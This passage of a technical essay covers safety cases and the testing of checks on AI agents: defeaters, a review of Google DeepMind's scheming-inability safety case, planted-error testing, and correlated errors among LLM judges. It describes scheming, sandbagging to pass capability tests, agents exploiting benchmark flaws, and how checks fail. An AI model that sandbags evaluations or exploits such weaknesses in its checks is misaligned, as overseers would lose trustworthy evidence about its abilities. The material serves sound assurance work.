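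*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) made a systematic search for defeaters part of a broader method. Safety-case authors must explain in ordinary language why the system has the properties they claim, and support each step with explicit reasoning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that they can develop counter-cases, which are full arguments for the opposite conclusion. The aim of the method is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

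*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how Assurance 2.0 handles a defeater. The team investigates it and gathers evidence. If the evidence refutes the defeater, the team can drop it from the assessment. If some doubt remains, the team can openly accept it as a residual doubt. Until the team has refuted or accepted every defeater, the safety case is incomplete and its main claim is unsupported. Under this rule, the Nimrod's open hazards should have stopped the sign-off, but such a rule works only if the person who signs has read the list of open hazards.

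Authors can also fill a safety case with objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a standard record for each defeater, stating why someone raised or dismissed it, the assumptions behind that decision, and how serious the consequences could be. Reviewers can then audit the dismissals, where a biased author could do the most damage.

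### Defeaters for a human approval step

Suppose a software company claims that its coding agent won't cause a serious loss of data because "a person approves every destructive command." Its evidence is a log of 412 deletion commands from the past three months, each with an approval next to it.

| Defeater | Type | How the company could investigate |
|---|---|---|
| A standing rule lets Python programs delete files without approval | Rebutting | Compare the log with the operating system's own record of deletions |
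| The log may record an approval when a prompt times out | Undermining | Let ten prompts expire and read the entries |
| People may approve commands without noticing the danger | Undercutting | Show reviewers planted dangerous commands that can't run |

The comparison shows 30 deletions that nobody approved. This confirms the first defeater, so the claim is false. The company removes the standing rule, repeats the comparison the following month and finds no unapproved deletions. It can then record the defeater as refuted for the new configuration. If someone later adds another standing rule, the company has to reopen the defeater.

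The log records all ten expired prompts as refusals, so the second defeater is wrong. The company dismisses the defeater and keeps the test result with the reason for the dismissal.

The third is harder to answer. Data can be lost even when every command has a real approval, so more log entries won't help. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, and the company has no reason to assume that its own staff do much better. If the agent proposed 20 harmful deletions a year, reviewers with the testers' refusal rate would approve about 17.

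The company could respond by adding nightly backups that the agent can't reach and successfully testing that they can be restored. Each bad approval would then destroy at most a day's work, and a named manager could accept that remaining loss as a residual doubt. The claim would also need rewording, perhaps to "a person decides on every deletion, and the company can restore any file as it was the night before". Without backups, the defeater would remain unresolved, and the company could not honestly make a safety case for letting the agent delete important files.

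### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

AI developers have begun to publish similar arguments about their models. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Write *H* for severe harm through scheming, *S* for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and *A* for basic situational awareness, such as a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. In simplified form, the argument is:

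1. *H* requires both *S* and *A*.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks *S* or lacks *A*.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause *H*.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to examine them in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this for three months. The review shows what Assurance 2.0 can find, but it isn't an independent test of the method because Bloomfield helped create it.

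Google DeepMind supports the first premise partly with the claim that people under its default oversight can't cause severe harm. The safety case labels the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper. They found a short analogy with human employees, whose supervisors have historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging the company.

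They offered two counterexamples. One was the CrowdStrike outage, which involved no stealth. The other was an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. That loss is below the $1 billion threshold Barrett and colleagues had set for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the threshold and is a strong counterexample to the claim about people. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to get a harmful change past a reviewer.

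The second premise depends on tests in which the model performed poorly at stealth and situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely these results would be if the model lacked the abilities than if it had them. The same comparison determines how much evidence passing any check provides. They judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacks the specific abilities tested, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use.

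One reason for doubt is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. If a capable schemer would hide its abilities, a harmless model and a dangerous one would both score poorly. Barrett and colleagues criticize the safety case for not proving that sandbagging was absent. Proof is probably too much to ask, but the case needs some evidence, because the entire second premise depends on the model not having sandbagged.

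The review also found that Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm or specified whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the safety case had been used to decide on deployment or written only as research. Without these details, a reviewer can't tell how strong the argument needs to be.

The safety case does list some of its own defeaters, and Barrett and colleagues praise it as unusually explicit. But Google DeepMind concludes that the case will hold in the near future without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they are acceptable. Google DeepMind left known doubts unresolved, as BAE Systems did with the Nimrod. But BAE Systems concealed the scale of its doubts, while Google DeepMind published its own, which importantly gave outsiders something to challenge.

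### How reviewers judge confidence

Some researchers try to express confidence in a safety case numerically. In *Certus* (2025), a language for such calculations, supporting evidence raises confidence in a claim and a defeater, or objection, lowers it. Software checks that the author's formulas follow 12 rules for handling defeaters. The check can catch a formula in which a defeater raises confidence, but it won't correct an author who gives a serious defeater too little weight. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence to create an illusion of rigour.

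Barrett and colleagues tried the likelihood comparison described above but reported only verbal ratings. They considered the numbers too subjective, and many tests overlapped, so counting each as separate evidence would have exaggerated their combined strength. They found the ratings less useful than the discussion, which helped the reviewers who took part. They gave no confidence rating for the safety case as a whole because too many defeaters were unresolved.

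They also recommend that reviewers write down their own view of the main risks and weakest steps before reading the developer's assessment, which protects them from adopting the developer's assumptions. Following Leveson's advice, the team set out to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, and wrote three counter-cases challenging the use of test results, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about the developer's processes and organization. Reviewers with this aim may develop a confirmation bias of their own, so the developer needs a chance to answer. Google DeepMind had only limited contact with the team, clarifying its main claim at the start and receiving a draft for comment near the end.

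Other outside reviewers have had closer contact with the developer. METR, the evaluation organization, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, including one on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases since at least 2024, but there is still no settled standard for who must review them or what a reviewer may see. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers publish as much as they can and give trusted reviewers controlled access to evidence that must stay confidential.

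Time is another constraint, since one round of this review took about four person-months. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected the safety case for problems they found very early, and asked for the missing risk analysis and system description before continuing. Their review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and too late to affect the model's release.

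## How to test a check

A team learns more about a check by giving it bad work than by reading its pass rate. The procedure below works for any check in the refund pipeline, including a schema, a judge or a manager's approval. The easiest tests come first because a check that fails them should be repaired before the team runs the rest.

1. Submit empty and plainly wrong refunds.
2. Submit pairs of refunds that differ only in that one of them contains an error.
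3. Plant realistic errors in everyday work without warning anyone who runs the pipeline.
4. Switch the check off and see whether anyone notices.
5. Make the check fail and confirm that no money moves.

The payment tool should treat every planted refund as a test, so that a missed error pays nobody.

### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. In those tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark records a pass if the database stays the same. Only 6% of the retail tasks are like this, so doing nothing scores much lower there.

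The same paper found that the judge in WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A". *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether agents can attack phone apps, checks for this kind of fault by running an exploit that takes no action and seeing whether its probes still report an attack.

The refund shop can send its schema check an empty object and its judge an empty transcript, then try a refund on an order that doesn't exist. All of these should fail. When the agent should refuse a request, the right result is an unchanged database, which an agent that does nothing would also produce. The check should therefore also require a record that the agent looked up the order and told the customer why it was refusing.

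Suspiciously good results deserve the same attention. When Zhu and colleagues ran mock attacks on a security benchmark, agents kept passing one type of task because they could reach a supposedly forbidden server directly from their own network.

### Matched pairs of right and wrong work

Realistic errors are harder to catch than empty work. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took 193 correct runs of an agent working with simulated hospital records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six judge models then assessed the originals and the copies separately.

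The score is the share of pairs in which a judge flagged only the faulty run, minus the share in which it flagged only the correct one. This equals Youden's *J* for the pairs. The table covers errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged. The judges were told to examine every step.

| What the judge read | *J* | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
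| The agent's tool calls as well | 0.46 | 39% |
| The hospital system's responses as well | 0.81 | 7% |

Judges that read only the final answer could not tell the correct run in a pair from the flawed one, because both gave the same answer. If the test had included only flawed runs, these judges would have appeared to catch about half of the errors. The benchmark's own grader missed one type of error completely, accepting all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check.

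Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, to test whether judges were reacting to the editing itself. The shop could reword a customer's complaint for the same purpose. Its faulty pairs should differ in one fact that matters, such as the price paid ($60 or $80), the days since delivery (30 or 31), or whether the refund is the first or second.

A planted error also has to affect something the agent uses. If the shop corrupts a delivery date that the agent never reads, a correct refund doesn't show whether the check works. *SSCBench* (2026), which studies when such tests count as evidence, includes a run only if the agent can solve the task without the fault. Its main analysis covers only runs in which the fault took effect and the agent then used the affected fact.

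### From radar screens to airport X-rays

People and agents may behave differently when they know a test is under way, so the next step is to plant errors in ordinary work. Gerald Weinberg described an early use of this idea in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). Radar operators spent eight-hour shifts watching for aircraft that very rarely appeared, and the system added artificial ones to their screens. Tests had shown that operators needed some artificial events to stay alert. Because the system generated the artificial aircraft, it could also estimate how well each operator was doing.

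Weinberg proposed hiding known errors in programs in the same way. Harlan Mills of IBM used planted bugs to monitor how many faults testers were finding. If testers find 18 of 20 planted bugs along with 45 real ones, they have probably found about 90% of the real bugs and missed about five. This works only if the planted bugs are as hard to find as the real ones. (Mutation testing also seeds faults, but it measures the tests rather than the number of bugs left.)

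Airports now do this with X-ray screening. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. The extra targets help because rarity itself causes misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did.

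*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the threats projected onto X-ray images of baggage. That probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. Screeners who rated a sample of the images judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. A refund planted to test a check would be unrealistic in the same way if it were for "Test Customer".

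Undercover tests at American airports went much worse. In 2015, testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*). A source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that 80% was "in the ballpark" for the failure rate in a later round.

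These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88%. DHS OIG (2019), the inspector general's office responsible for the tests, explained that the 2015 round involved body scanners and threats hidden under clothing. The testers also knew the screening procedures in detail. But the contrast gives the refund shop a reason to plant some errors at the start of the pipeline, in a customer's message or an order record, as well as just before each gate.

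Tests are hard to keep secret. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, describes covert tests that airports' own security staff ran. When an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed covert, and one small airport had trouble finding role players whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. The refund shop should therefore have someone outside the refund team choose and time the planted errors.

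### How many errors to plant

If a check passes a share *f* of wrong refunds and the shop plants *n* independent errors, the chance that the check catches them all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At *f* = 5% and *n* = 59, this is 4.8%. A check that catches all 59 therefore has a false-pass rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, the check must catch all of 299 planted errors.

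| Upper limit on the false-pass rate | Errors needed if the check catches all | Errors needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The shop should set the number in advance. If it repairs the check after a miss, it has to restart the count with new errors, because the repaired check will catch the old ones, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates did.

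The limit applies only to errors like those planted. Tests with 59 duplicate refunds provide no evidence about refunds to the wrong customer, and if the 59 are near-copies of one duplicate, they provide little evidence even about duplicates. Planting several types of error helps, but it leaves fewer examples of each. If the check catches 20 errors of each of three types, the shop can put the miss rate for that mixture below 5%, but for any single type only below about 14%.

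A check that blocks everything would also get a perfect score, so the shop has to submit correct refunds too. If 59 out of 59 pass, the false-block rate is below 5% with the same confidence. That may not be good enough, because a 5% rate would block 45 of the 900 correct refunds in the earlier example.

Human approvers need a longer test, because frequent planted errors would change the job being measured. At one planted error per 100 prompts, 59 errors require 5,900 prompts. The shop can pool results across its managers, but the average could then miss one manager who approves everything.

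Planting errors can't practically show that a check's failure rate is very low. Showing that a check passes fewer than one wrong refund in a million would take about three million planted errors, and the check would have to catch them all. Butler and Finelli make a similar argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also conclude that experiments can't justify the assumption that separate programs fail independently, which engineers would need in order to multiply several modest failure rates into a very low one.

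### Switch the check off, then make it fail

For the fourth step, the shop replaces the judge with a line of code that approves everything, in a copy of the pipeline or with another gate behind it, and waits to see whether anyone notices. The jump to 100% should be obvious to anyone watching if the judge normally passes 90% of refunds, but it is easy to overlook if the judge normally passes 98.6%. Submitting a known bad refund every morning gives a clearer signal, since the pipeline can stop and alert someone as soon as one passes.

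Airport screening lost one of its tests this way. GAO found that threat projection had been off for long periods on new X-ray machines with incompatible software. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of American airports reported no projection results, and TSA, the screening agency, had no process for confirming that every airport had reported.

A subtler test leaves the check running but corrupts its verdicts. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent would notice faulty validators. In some batches of 200 files, 20 rejected files received the scores of accepted ones. In others, 6 or 12 good files received a false error flag. The test also included unaltered batches that looked odd, so an agent that raised an alarm at every unusual number would not have done well.

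In the fifth step, the shop makes the judge reject a refund and then checks the payment provider's records for a payment, since the pipeline's own log might record a block that never happened. It repeats the test with a judge that crashes, times out or returns nonsense, with an agent that has used up its retries, and with a manager who never answers. None of these cases should end in a payment.

Someone also has to act on what the tests find. After 2015, TSA inspectors asked the agency to fix nine vulnerabilities that covert tests had revealed, but it had formally resolved none of them by September 2018, according to Defense Daily's account of a later audit.

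### Two checks that miss the same errors

Teams often add a second check, hoping it will catch what the first one misses. Suppose the shop has two checks, and each misses 10% of wrong refunds. If they fail independently, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of wrong refunds get past both. If they fail on exactly the same refunds, 10% get past both, and the second check adds nothing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. If the checks miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of wrong work, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

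P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both rates at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Wrong refunds that pass both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Having different authors doesn't guarantee that programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

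Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The specification was clear on these points, and the shared faults involved programmers at both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably easy to get wrong.

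The experiment covered only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the independence assumption predicts, not that multiple versions were useless. Their result has become relevant again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes.

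### How often language models share errors

Language models seem to share errors even more than those students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing both checks with better models may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

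*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote can't identify which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel of judges is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they amount to is

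*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Even so, the panel was worth about two votes when choosing the better of two responses, a separate task on which it was right far more often.

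Choosing models from different companies helps only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered at least as much as how different the models were.

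Pairwise correlations also can't show how often a larger group will fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models in one group failed together on 5.2% of mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. But the 52 models tested on 130 graduate-level science questions never all got the same question wrong. The risk depends on the task, so a team has to count joint failures on its own tasks.

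Planted errors make it easy to count the misses that two checks share. If each check misses 10 of 100 planted errors and the checks fail independently, they should share about one miss, and five or more shared misses would occur less than once in a thousand tests. If the overlap is large, the best remedy is probably to give the second check different evidence, such as the courier's records instead of the agent's summary.

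Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no answer key. The shop asks two judges separately whether an order arrived within 30 days and whether it arrived later than that. If both judges say yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the true date. The test gives only a minimum for shared errors, because judges that consistently choose the wrong date never contradict themselves.

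### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the check that was tested, and changing the model can make the check worse. In Ghafouri's comparison of six judges, MedGemma, a medically trained version of a general model, did worse than the general model of the same size, and it was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. A hospital could easily have chosen MedGemma because it seemed safer.

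A prompt change can make judges worse at detecting one type of error with little effect on their average performance. When Ghafouri added the agent's reasoning to the judges' input, overall performance hardly changed, but *J* for misreported clinical values fell by 0.18. Teams should therefore compare results for each error type before and after a change. After a schema change, they need new pairs that use the new fields.

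A check can stop working because something it depends on has changed. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in the benchmark OSWorld had broken because websites had changed their layout or addresses. As a result, one leading agent's measured success rate on those tasks was 28 percentage points too low.

The shop can run the empty refunds, the matched pairs and the forced failures automatically after every change, and repeat them weekly in case something outside the pipeline has changed. It should plant errors continuously at a low rate. Whenever a real error gets through, the shop should turn it into a new pair. A pass on that pair shows only that the repair for that error worked, and *AgentCheck* (2026), a tool for testing agents with injected faults, warns that such a result does not certify general safety.

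### What extra checks cost

Adding checks without measuring them can increase expense, delay and false confidence. Three checks that each block 5% of correct refunds will together block about 14% if their mistakes are independent. Knight and Leveson point out that even in hardware, redundancy can lower reliability, because extra components add ways to fail.

The shop can't judge a verifier by its price either. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, five verifiers judged the same 2,586 requirements with the same underlying model. The best reached an F1 of 0.96 and cost $298, while another cost $2,058 and reached 0.92. The cheapest cost $76 but scored only 0.65. On 637 matched pairs, the $298 verifier also caught 97% of planted faults and flagged 2% of clean runs.

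The shop can use planted errors to work out whether another check is worth adding. The strict check from the earlier example passes 10 of 100 wrong refunds. A second check with the same error rates and a correlation of 0.39 with the first would catch about 5.5 of those 10, saving about $330 at $60 each. It would also block up to 9 of the 891 correct refunds that the first check passes. At a correlation of 0.9, it would catch about one wrong refund and save roughly $55, for the same running cost. The shop would then do better to drop the second check and spend the money on improving the first.
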